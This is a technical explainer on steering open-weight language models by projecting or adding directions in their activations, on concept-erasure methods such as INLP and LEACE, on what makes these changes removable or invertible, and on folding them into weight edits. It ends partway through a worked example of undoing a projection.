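# Reversible activation interventions and weight edits in open-weight language models

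## Weights, activations and the ways to change a model's behaviour

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Its weights are numbers set during training. They are stored in a file and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are numbers it computes from the weights and the prompt while it runs, and they are kept only while the computation uses them.

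Someone with access to a model's weights and activations can change its behaviour by altering either. Researchers call a change to the activations reversible because it leaves the weight file unchanged and lasts only while someone applies it. A change to the weights stays until someone restores the original values. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

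### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. To process the last token, "is", in the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first looks it up in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights used in much of the early research, each row holds 1,600 numbers. The token's row is the starting value of its residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

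Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, here "capital" and "France": each of its several heads scores the tokens so far, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and mixes the tokens' vectors in those proportions after multiplying them by learned matrices. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), works on the one token alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their results to the stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly adapted, layer $\ell$ does this:

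$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation, LN) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

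Ideally, "Paris" gets the highest score. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. It keeps some results for the earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows this network with the weights in grey and the states of the stream in green. The embedding and unembedding matrices are weights, as are the matrices inside each attention head and MLP. The stream is made of activations. The shares that the attention heads compute are also activations, although the literature calls them "attention weights". GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide, so it produces 48 × 1,600 = 76,800 residual-stream activations for each token, compared with its 1.5 billion stored weights.

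Interventions are easy because the residual stream is a sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Anyone with access to the stream can add another vector, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. The vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove what earlier layers added.

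### Directions, and how far the linear picture holds

Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no particular reason for a single number in the activation vector, such as the 412th, to mean anything by itself, and researchers look at directions instead. A direction $r$ is a vector of length one in the space of activations, and the dot product $r \cdot h$ measures how much of the activation $h$ lies along it. If some $r$ is associated with long answers, $r \cdot h$ should tend to be large when the model is about to give one, and moving $h$ in the opposite direction might shorten the answer.

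The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent features (properties of the input) as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, on which models represent all their features this way, from a weak form, on which they represent some this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two decent reasons to expect something like this. Networks contain many matrix multiplications, which can handle directions with little distortion, and layer normalisation rescales vectors, so it may favour features that are preserved when a vector's length changes.

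The best-known evidence comes from a small transformer that learned to predict moves in Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that in 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) to tell white discs from black ones, and the probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe reached 99 per cent accuracy when trained to tell the player's own discs from the opponent's. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of the player's and opponent's discs rather than black and white ones.

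Other features are not well described by a single direction. The survey lists work that found days of the week and months of the year on a circle in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, and numbers on a spiral in models doing two-digit addition. Whether a model represents a relation linearly also seems to depend on how often the two things occur together in the training data. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map links countries to their capitals, but researchers found none linking companies to their chief executives. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* seems right to call the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, while granting that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

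The weak form, by contrast, is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some" features the claim covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to tie every claim of linearity to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and to state whether the model uses the information or it is merely present in the activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates storing features linearly from reading them out linearly. The second paper also proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when features are both stored and read out linearly. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. If a model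 stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and pushing activations along one can also affect the features whose directions overlap with it.

Changing behaviour depends on the part of the hypothesis about use. A probe might predict answer length very accurately from a direction that the later layers don't use, in which case pushing along it would have no effect. The only way to find out whether a direction affects behaviour is to push along it. Theory doesn't help much here, because the formal results that Lee and colleagues review cover the last layer, whereas experimenters get their best results in the middle layers. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reply that steering only needs the network to have places where adding a vector has a predictable effect, even if the hypothesis doesn't hold everywhere. That is reasonable,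 but anyone who builds an intervention still has to show that their own model has such a place for the behaviour they want to change.

### From smile vectors to steering

People were doing arithmetic on internal vectors well before language models got large. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues showed that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". (The trick was patchier than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues report that one popular set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of analogies on early tests and under 30 per cent on a larger one.)

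Image models came next. They turn a latent vector, which is a list of numbers, into a picture. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) averaged the latent vectors of face photographs that had some attribute, such as eyeglasses, and subtracted the average for faces without it. Adding the difference to another face's vector gave that face glasses. But the vector for "man" tended to add a moustache too, because the two went together in the data. The "smile vector" in *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) at first had a gender bias for a similar reason, until the researcher balanced the sample. The problem persists in language models, where a vector for answer length could also pick up formality if the long examples were the formal ones.

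In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) instead removed internal feature maps from a model that generated pictures of bedrooms. They fitted a classifier to find which maps corresponded to windows, then dropped 200 of them. The model mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place.

The landmark example in text is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. With this one unit out of 4,096, they could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent using all the units. Without changing the weights, they could also make the network write favourable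 or unfavourable reviews by holding the unit at 1 or −1 during generation, though the unfavourable ones occasionally included a cheerful sentence.

The methods now in use date largely from 2023. Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which was slow. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed one directly from the model's activations. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, scaled the difference and added it to the residual stream for a new prompt. The model still worked with these additions, although it had not been trained to accept them. With a "weddings" vector at the best layer, over 90 per cent of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2 per cent without it. The test used only one prompt and 200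 completions per setting, and counting words is a poor measure of the text's quality.

Later that year Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering*. The paper covered both reading a concept from activations and controlling it, and described adding a vector as well as projecting one out. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), surveyed more than 130 papers in the field.

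### What each kind of change touches

Steering is one of several ways to get a different answer out of a model. Suppose that the aim is shorter answers.

| Kind of change | What it alters | How to get shorter answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | Put "answer in two sentences" before each question |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | Train on examples of short answers and save a new checkpoint (a file of the model's weights) |
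| LoRA adapter | A small trained addition to the weights | Train only the addition, then load it beside the model or merge it in |
| Weight edit | The weights, through direct calculation | Compute a change to certain matrices and store the result |
| Activation intervention | The activations, during inference | Add a steering vector at some layer, or project a direction out |

Ostermann and colleagues compare three of these methods to ways of changing a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

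LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can be easy or hard to undo, depending on how the result is saved. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix, which holds 2.56 million numbers, a rank-8 addition takes only 25,600. An operator can go back to $W$ by dropping $BA$, as long as $BA$ is stored in its own file. Once someone merges the two and saves only the sum, the operator can no longer recover $W$ from that file alone.

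The field's terminology makes the distinction between changing activations and changing weights even less clear. Zou and colleagues also describe a representation-level training method, which tunes low-rank adapters until the model's activations match a chosen target. The objective concerns activations, but the result is a set of trained weights that the user can merge into the model. Wehner and colleagues count both such methods and steering as representation engineering, so a reader can't infer from that label that the change can be switched off.

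"Reversible" has more than one sense, and an operator who kept the old checkpoint can undo fine-tuning by loading it again. Ostermann and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse and methods that leave the model's weights unchanged as often trivial to undo.

### What an open-weight release hands over

A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines. Its customers send text and get text back. They can change the prompt, and perhaps pay for fine-tuning, but they can't access the activations unless the company builds a way to do it.

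Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weight file and can copy, retrain or edit it. They can also attach hooks, which are pieces of code that run whenever a given layer produces its output and can read or replace that output. Common software libraries such as PyTorch support hooks directly, so attaching or detaching one takes only a line or two of code. A hook is part of the program that runs the weights rather than part of the weights, and the downloader controls that program. A publisher who relies on a hook to shape the model's behaviour can ship the code with the file and recommend it, but has no technical way to keep it running on someone else's machine.

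The publisher also cannot recall the file. It can take down the download page, release a corrected version or change the terms for the next release, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

Suppose a small firm has downloaded such a model to answer customers' questions. The answers are too long for people reading on their phones, so the firm wants them shorter. In a few months it may want the long answers back, perhaps only for some customers. Any of the five kinds of change could shorten the answers. Before choosing one, the firm needs to know what undoing the change would restore and what it must keep to be able to undo it.

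## What an activation projection does and what switching it off restores

The firm could shorten its model's answers with an activation projection, a hook that measures how much of each activation lies along the "long answer" direction and removes that part. If the firm detaches the hook, the model computes its answers as it did before. But the projection itself destroys information, so nobody can work out the old activation from the new one. People use "reversible" in several senses, and the projection is reversible in only some of them.

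### Taking out a direction

Any activation $h$ splits into a part along the unit vector $d$ and a part at right angles to it. The part along $d$ is $d$ multiplied by the dot product $d \cdot h$, and subtracting it leaves

$$h' = h - d\,(d \cdot h) = (I - dd^\top)\,h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and $dd^\top$ is the matrix that turns $h$ into $d(d \cdot h)$. Since $d \cdot d = 1$, we get $d \cdot h' = d \cdot h - d \cdot h = 0$, so the new activation $h'$ has no component along $d$. The part of $h$ perpendicular to $d$ stays the same.

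The formula works only if $d$ has length one. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean activation without a concept from the mean with it, and treat rescaling the difference to length one as optional. Rescaling is optional when the vector is added to the activation, because the strength setting can compensate for the vector's length. In a projection, a vector of length two makes the subtracted part four times too large, which leaves the activation with minus three times its original component along $d$.

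Some behaviours need several directions. With $k$ of them, all of length one and at right angles to one another, as the columns of a matrix $V$, the projection becomes

$$h' = (I - VV^\top)\,h$$

The projection also has a graded form, $h' = h - \alpha\,d(d \cdot h)$. At $\alpha = 0$ the activation is unchanged, at 0.5 its component along $d$ is halved, and at 1 that component is removed. Above 1 the component has the opposite sign, and at 2 it also has its original size, so the new activation is a reflection of the old one.

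Removing a component sets it to zero, which isn't necessarily a neutral value. Suppose the component along the "long answer" direction is usually about 2 before a short answer and 6 before a long one. A full projection pushes it to 0, below its usual value even before a short answer. The formula $h' = h - d\,(d \cdot (h - \mu))$ instead sets the component to its average by subtracting only its deviation from the mean activation $\mu$.

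The projection discards how much of an activation lies along $d$, so different activations can give the same result. For example, let $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4, 12)$. Their dot product is $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$, the part of $h$ along $d$ is $(3, 4, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 0, 12)$. For $g = (0.6, 0.8, 12)$, the dot product with $d$ is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, the part along $d$ is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and subtracting it also leaves $(0, 0, 12)$.

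### Three meanings of "reversible"

In mathematics, an operation is invertible if its result determines its input. This projection isn't invertible, because it maps $h$, $g$ and every other vector of the form $(0.6t, 0.8t, 12)$ to $(0, 0, 12)$. The result doesn't contain the value of $t$. Someone who had saved that value for $h$, which is 5, could reconstruct $h$, but a hook doesn't normally save it.

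People who run models usually call an intervention reversible if they can remove it and get the old model back. A projection in a hook is removable even though it has no inverse, because removing it doesn't require recovering $h$ from $h'$. The next time the model runs on a prompt, it computes $h$ afresh from the weights and the prompt, neither of which the hook changed. Wehner and colleagues mean removability when they list, among the advantages of representation engineering, that operators can turn steering on or off and adjust it for each request.

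Detaching the hook does not undo what the model did while the hook was on. A customer who got a uselessly curt answer during that time might also want the firm to undo that.

So a full projection is removable but not invertible, and removing it does not undo its past effects. Removability matters most for the firm's decision about answer length. Invertibility matters to anyone who has stored activations from a steered run and wants to recover what they would have been at that layer without the hook. It also matters to anyone who wants to delete information, because an inverse would make that information recoverable.

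### Which operations have an inverse

Addition is the easy case: whoever added a fixed vector can subtract it again. A partial projection also has an inverse for every strength except exactly 1:

$$(I - \alpha\,dd^\top)^{-1} = I + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,dd^\top$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the vector $(3, 4, 12)$ becomes $(1.5, 2, 12)$. The factor $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is 1, so the inverse adds $(1.5, 2, 0)$ and restores $(3, 4, 12)$. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the factor is 99, so the inverse multiplies what remains along $d$ by 100, including any rounding error. An almost complete projection can therefore be inverted in exact arithmetic, but the inverse may be of little use with the 16-bit numbers that many models use.

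At $\alpha = 2$ the formula returns the same operation, a reflection, because reflecting twice restores the original activation. Gaintseva and colleagues use the full projection to erase a concept and the reflection to switch it to its opposite. In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) start from a reflection because it preserves an activation's length. They observed that activations in the same layer have roughly the same length, which adding a large vector can change. To choose the plane of reflection, they train a linear probe that separates activations for wanted behaviour from those for unwanted behaviour.

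The full method turns each unwanted activation by a predicted angle instead of simply reflecting it. A small network predicts the angle from the activation, and the turn stays within the plane that contains the activation and its mirror image. The method leaves unchanged any activation that the probe already classifies as wanted. Undoing the turn would require the predicted angle, which depended on the now overwritten activation. A turned activation may also land on the same point as one that was never turned.

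With rotations, everything hangs on a preposition. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, choose a plane $P$ in activation space with two perpendicular unit vectors. The first, $b_1$, is the direction for the behaviour, and $b_2$ comes from the main way in which that direction varies between layers. They then describe two operations. One turns every activation *by* the same angle, and turning by the opposite angle undoes it. The other turns every activation *to* the same angle $\theta$:

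$$h' = h - \operatorname{proj}_P(h) + \lVert \operatorname{proj}_P(h) \rVert\,(b_1\cos\theta + b_2\sin\theta)$$

Turning $h$ to the angle $\theta$ replaces its component in the plane, $\operatorname{proj}_P(h)$, with one of the same length at angle $\theta$, so the original angle is lost. If the plane consists of the first two coordinates, turning $(3, 4, 12)$ by 90° gives $(-4, 3, 12)$, but turning it to 90° gives $(0, 5, 12)$, the same result as for $(5, 0, 12)$ and $(4, 3, 12)$. Vu and Nguyen define both versions but steer by turning activations to a fixed angle, so Angular Steering as they use it has no inverse. Their adaptive variant, which turns only activations with a positive component along $b_1$, has no inverse either.

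Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, instead turn activations by a fixed angle, and only in layers where the averages for two contrasting sets of prompts have opposite signs along the behaviour's direction. Their rotation is invertible. They also claim, wrongly, that turning to a fixed angle changes an activation's length. The part of the activation outside the rotation plane stays the same and the part inside keeps its length, so by Pythagoras the whole vector keeps its length too. Their counterexample shows only that turning an activation to 0° can move it, not that its length changes.

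| Operation on $h = (3, 4, 12)$, with $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ | Result | How to recover $h$ from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Add $2d$ | $(4.2, 5.6, 12)$ | Subtract $2d$ |
| Project with $\alpha = 0.5$ | $(1.5, 2, 12)$ | Multiply by $I + dd^\top$ |
| Project with $\alpha = 1$ | $(0, 0, 12)$ | Impossible |
| Reflect ($\alpha = 2$) | $(-3, -4, 12)$ | Reflect again |
| Rotate by 90° in the first two coordinates | $(-4, 3, 12)$ | Rotate by −90° |
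| Rotate to 90° in the first two coordinates | $(0, 5, 12)$ | Impossible |

All six are equally removable when they run in a hook.

### Erasing what a linear classifier can read

An operation meant to stop a model from using a piece of information must have no inverse. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about linear classifiers, which score a vector by a weighted sum of its numbers. If a linear operation has an inverse, a classifier with adjusted weights can undo it and read the property as well as before. For example, a projection with $\alpha = 0.9$ leaves a tenth of the component along $d$, so multiplying the classifier's weight on that component by ten restores the original score.

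Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict a property, then projects the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero. That classifier can no longer detect the property, but a new one can often still find it along another direction. INLP therefore repeats both steps on the projected vectors until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class. For a property with two values, each round removes one direction.

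Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear classifier told male-biased from female-biased words with 100 per cent accuracy before and 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds, which is no better than chance. A small non-linear network still reached 85.0 per cent, so the vectors still held gender information in a form that a linear classifier could not detect.

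A single projection can work about as well as INLP's thirty-five rounds. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out one direction, the difference between the two classes' means. Linear classifiers were then about as bad at telling the classes apart as they were after INLP, and the rest of the space changed less, with fewer words getting new nearest neighbours. INLP did better on one standard test of biased word associations.

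*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains why projecting out one direction can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual ones for training classifiers. A linear classifier's average score over a class depends only on the class's mean, so by Jensen's inequality its average loss is at least as large as it would be if every point sat at its class's mean. If the means are equal, all those points would get the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well. Projecting out the difference between two class means makes them equal, since $(I - dd^\top)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0$ when $d$ is the unit vector along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$.

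Many operations meet that condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the activations least on average. It subtracts the mean and whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then finds the component that goes with the concept, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a concept with two values, this comes down to

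$$h' = h - c\,\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

where $c$ points along the difference of means and $w$ is a second vector, scaled so that $w \cdot c = 1$. A plain projection uses $d$ both to measure the component and to remove it. LEACE removes along $c$ but measures with $w$, which takes account of correlations between coordinates.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Long and short answers differ on average only in the first coordinate. A plain projection sets that coordinate to zero, so $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. LEACE replaces it with the best linear guess from the second coordinate, so $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0.8, 1)$. Neither edit helps a linear classifier tell long answers from short ones, but the average squared change is 1 for the plain projection and 0.36 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues call LEACE's edit an oblique projection.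 Applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, but it doesn't move points at right angles to the surface they land on. Like the plain projection, it has no inverse.

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the plain projection along the difference of means is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and are white. The proof is correct, and they present it as a justification of ordinary steering. But a real layer's activations are unlikely to meet these conditions unless someone whitens them first, so the result is also a reason to expect the plain projection to disturb the activations more than necessary.

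Belrose and colleagues used LEACE and INLP to erase part-of-speech information, with 18 categories, from single layers of BERT, a 2018 language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left a linear classifier able to do better than guessing the most common category. The results also differed on where BERT uses the information, since INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Because INLP deleted nearly half the space, it's hard to say how much of its damage came from losing part-of-speech information.

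The guarantee is limited for steering because it covers only linear classifiers, while the layers that process the edited activation contain non-linear MLPs. However, Belrose and colleagues found evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly readable information. When they erased part-of-speech information at the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. They had to fit the projections one layer at a time, from first to last, because each projection changes the activations that later layers receive. Projections fitted separately on the unedited model may fail to erase the concept when used together.

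The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the projection, and only the averages over all of that data. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this causes trouble when the erased property is associated with something the model needs. Suppose that 60 per cent of the firm's long answers and 20 per cent of its short ones respond to complaints. Within complaints, long and short answers have the same mean activation $m_1$, and within all other questions they share the mean $m_0$. The overall means are then $0.6m_1 + 0.4m_0$ for long answers and $0.2m_1 + 0.8m_0$ for short ones, a difference of $0.4(m_1 - m_0)$. Making the overall means equal forces $m_1 = m_0$, and then a linear classifier can't recognise complaints either. So if the firm erases length overall, either length stays readable among complaints or complaints can no longer be recognised linearly.

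He, Li and colleagues tested this on four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. After LEACE, the erased attribute was still detectable within groups in all four. The severity may differ in language models, but the arithmetic applies to any vectors.

### An edit at selected steps

A hook can also decide when to act. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, apply a graded projection to the last activation before the unembedding matrix, and only at a chosen set of positions $S$ in the text:

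$$h_t' = (I - \alpha VV^\top)\,h_t \quad \text{for } t \in S$$

The activation passes through unchanged at every other position. $V$ is computed from pairs of completions to the same prompt, one desirable and one not. Each pair gives a difference between final activations, and the columns of $V$ are the main directions in which these differences vary around their average.

Multiplying the edited activation by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives $W_U(I - \alpha VV^\top)h_t$. The scores are the same whether the bracketed factor is applied to the activation or to $W_U$, so one could store the changed matrix as a weight edit. HeadEdit leaves $W_U$ unchanged and edits the activation instead, which lets it act at only some positions. A permanently changed matrix would need extra code to do this.

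One test behaviour was calling an external tool, such as a search engine, for questions the model could have answered directly. The edit cut Qwen3-4B's rate of such calls from 97.8 to 52.9 per cent and raised its share of correct decisions about tools from 57.0 to 66.1 per cent. On Llama-3.2-3B, the edit raised the share of correct decisions from 63.2 to 67.0 per cent, but an older method that adds a steering vector reached 70.0 per cent.

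### What remains after the hook is gone

Removing the hook restores what the model computes from its weights and a given prompt. During a conversation, however, the model also uses results from earlier turns, and some of these remain after the hook is removed.

The key-value cache can retain a hook's effects after the hook is detached, which is easy to miss. For each earlier token, the cache holds two vectors per layer, a key and a value, which attention reads when the model processes a new token. If a hook changes the residual stream after layer 24, every later layer computes its keys and values from the changed stream. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, after 300 tokens with the hook on, the cache for layers 25 to 48 holds 24 × 300 × 3,200 numbers, about 23 million, computed from steered activations. If the hook is then detached, the next token still attends to those keys and values. This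 follows from how attention works and isn't an experimental finding. How much it affects the answers will depend on the model, the layer and the strength of the intervention.

HeadEdit should leave no such trace, because it acts after the last layer, when the model has already computed the current token's keys and values. It can still change which token comes next, and that token's keys and values then go into the cache.

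Some serving programs share cached entries between requests that begin with the same text, such as the firm's standing instructions to the model. If the hook is on for one customer and off for another, and the program matches entries by text alone, the second customer may get an answer computed partly from the first customer's steered activations. The firm can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each setting.

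Clearing the cache and recomputing it from the text replaces the keys and values stored while the projection was on, but the text still includes the answers the modified model wrote. If ten of those answers are terse, they act as examples in the prompt, and the unmodified model may well continue in that style. To remove this influence too, the firm has to start a new conversation.

Text written with the hook on can also be reused after the hook is off. An agent, which is a model that a program lets act over many steps, may save notes to a memory file and read them again weeks later. If the steered agent left a detail out of a note to keep it short, turning the hook off won't bring the detail back. The firm might also fine-tune the model on its logs. Training on the short answers produced with the hook on would put the brevity into the weights, and removing it would then require the old checkpoint.

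### Testing a rollback

To check whether the original model is back, an operator can compare its logits (the scores it gives each possible next token) from before the projection was switched on and after it was switched off. Logits are better than answers because answers can differ even when the model is restored, since a tiny numerical difference can decide between two nearly tied tokens and change the rest of the text. Answers can also miss a hook left on at low strength, which may shift every score without changing the top one.

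The comparison has to allow for differences the hook didn't cause. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and the order in which they add the pieces can depend on how many requests they are handling at once. The same model may therefore give slightly different logits for the same prompt on two runs.

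A reasonable test goes like this:

1. Before attaching anything, compute a hash of the weight file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do. Run a fixed set of prompts and save the logits. Include questions that the model normally answers at length, since the hook ought to affect those most.
2. Run the same prompts several more times, with the batch sizes that the service uses, and note the largest difference between runs. This is the tolerance.
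3. Attach the hook and run them again. If the differences aren't well above the tolerance, the prompts can't detect the hook and the test is worthless.
4. Detach every hook, clear the cache and repeat the hash and the prompts. The hash must match exactly, and the logits must match within the tolerance.

The hash covers the file on disk, but the program works with a copy in memory, which someone may have edited without saving. Restarting the program from the checked file discards any such edit and clears the cache. It doesn't remove the hook if the start-up script attaches it again, so it's worth comparing logits even after a restart.

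The operator can use the same set-up to measure the cache's effect. After a steered conversation, they detach the hook and compute the next-token logits twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache recomputed from the same text. The weights and the text are the same both times, so any difference beyond the tolerance comes from the stored keys and values.

The firm can't find the notes and logs the model wrote while the hook was on in any of these ways. To find them, it needs a record of when the hook was on and for whom.

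## Writing the same change into the weights and undoing it later

A hook shortens answers only in a program that runs it. The firm may prefer to put the change in the model file, so that any program that loads the file gives short answers without running extra code for each token. If the change is a projection, this takes one calculation per matrix. Undoing it takes some planning, because the new file no longer contains the part of the weights that the projection removed.

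### From a hook to an edited matrix

Suppose that a weight matrix $W$ multiplies an input $z$ and the layer adds the result, $Wz$, to the residual stream. A hook that projects this output along the unit vector $d$ computes

$$Wz - d\,(d^\top W z) = \big(W - d\,(d^\top W)\big)\,z = W'z$$

The two sides are equal for every $z$ because matrix multiplication gives the same result however we group the factors. So the firm can compute $W' = W - d(d^\top W)$ once, store it in place of $W$ and remove the hook. The row $d^\top W$ has one entry for each column of $W$, and each entry measures how strongly the corresponding input pushes the output along $d$. If the layer adds a bias (a constant vector $b$), the firm also has to remove its component along $d$, giving $b' = b - d(d \cdot b)$.

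More than one matrix usually writes $d$ to the stream. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, list the matrices that typically write to the stream: the token embedding, the output matrix of each attention part and the second matrix of each MLP. GPT-2-XL has 98 such matrices, two in each of its 48 layers plus one embedding for tokens and one for positions.

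If the firm edits all of them, the model behaves exactly as it would with a hook that projects the stream after the embedding and again after each addition. If the stream $h$ has no component along $d$ and the next part of the model adds $\Delta$, the hook turns $h + \Delta$ into $h + \Delta - d(d \cdot \Delta)$, because $d \cdot h = 0$. The edited matrix leads to the same sum. The stream has no component along $d$ after the edited embedding, so the same argument applies at each addition up to the last layer.

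GPT-2-XL uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the end, so editing the embedding also changes the scoring unless the output layer has its own copy of the matrix.

The equivalence does not hold for many hooks that people use. A hook that projects a direction out of the residual stream only after layer 24 still lets the first 24 layers read that direction. Editing the matrices in those layers would stop them from reading it, and editing layer 24 alone would leave in the stream whatever the earlier layers wrote along it.

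A partial projection also has different effects as a hook and as a weight edit. If a hook halves the stream's component along $d$ after each of three additions, an initial component of 8 falls to 1. Halving what each matrix writes halves that component only once, to 4. This difference disappears at full strength, since projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once.

Some models also put a non-linear step between the matrix and the residual stream. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each attention and MLP block before adding it to the stream, and the normalised vector can have a component along $d$ even when the matrix's output has none.

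A conditional hook can't be written into a weight matrix. Suppose a hook removes the component along $d$ only when that component is positive. If it changes the output for an input $z$, it leaves the output for $-z$ unchanged. No matrix $W'$ can do this, because $W'(-z)$ is always $-W'z$.

A stored matrix also cannot reproduce a hook that acts only at certain positions, like the one in HeadEdit. An experiment with LoRA adapters suggests that this can matter a good deal. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) switched trained adapters on for only some tokens, in 18 models and on 6 tasks. Adapters that were on only while the model processed the input kept 83 per cent of the gain from training, and those that were on only while it generated the answer kept 12 per cent.

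### Adding a constant vector

Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", but *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a steering vector as a change to the bias. A steering vector seems easier to store than a projection because it's the same for every input.

Both claims hold, but for different architectures. Xu and colleagues write every linear layer as $Wz + b$. Adding a vector $v$ with strength $m$ gives $Wz + (b + mv)$, so the firm can store $b + mv$ as the new bias. If the layer has no bias, the firm would need a matrix $W'$ with $W'z = Wz + mv$ for every $z$. Setting $z = 0$ gives $0 = mv$, so no such matrix exists unless the added vector is zero.

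GPT-2-XL can store the vector in the biases of the matrices that write to its residual stream. Most newer models lack these biases. Of the 18 models that Gröger and colleagues studied, 13 have no biases at all, and the other five have them only on the matrices that compute attention's queries, keys and values.

Those five allow a partial workaround. Attention averages the value vectors with weights that sum to one, so adding a constant $c$ to every value vector adds $c$ to the average, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns that into a constant $W_O c$. The firm could therefore store $v$ if some value bias $c$ satisfies $W_O c = v$. In many models, several attention heads share each value vector, so $c$ has fewer free numbers than $v$ and most vectors cannot be stored this way.

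The firm can also add a new parameter to the model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) does this for Qwen2 models, using a modified layer that adds a stored vector to its output. The vector is saved with the model but only works in programs that include the modified layer, so this method loses some of the benefit of replacing hooks.

### What it takes to undo a projection

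Take $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

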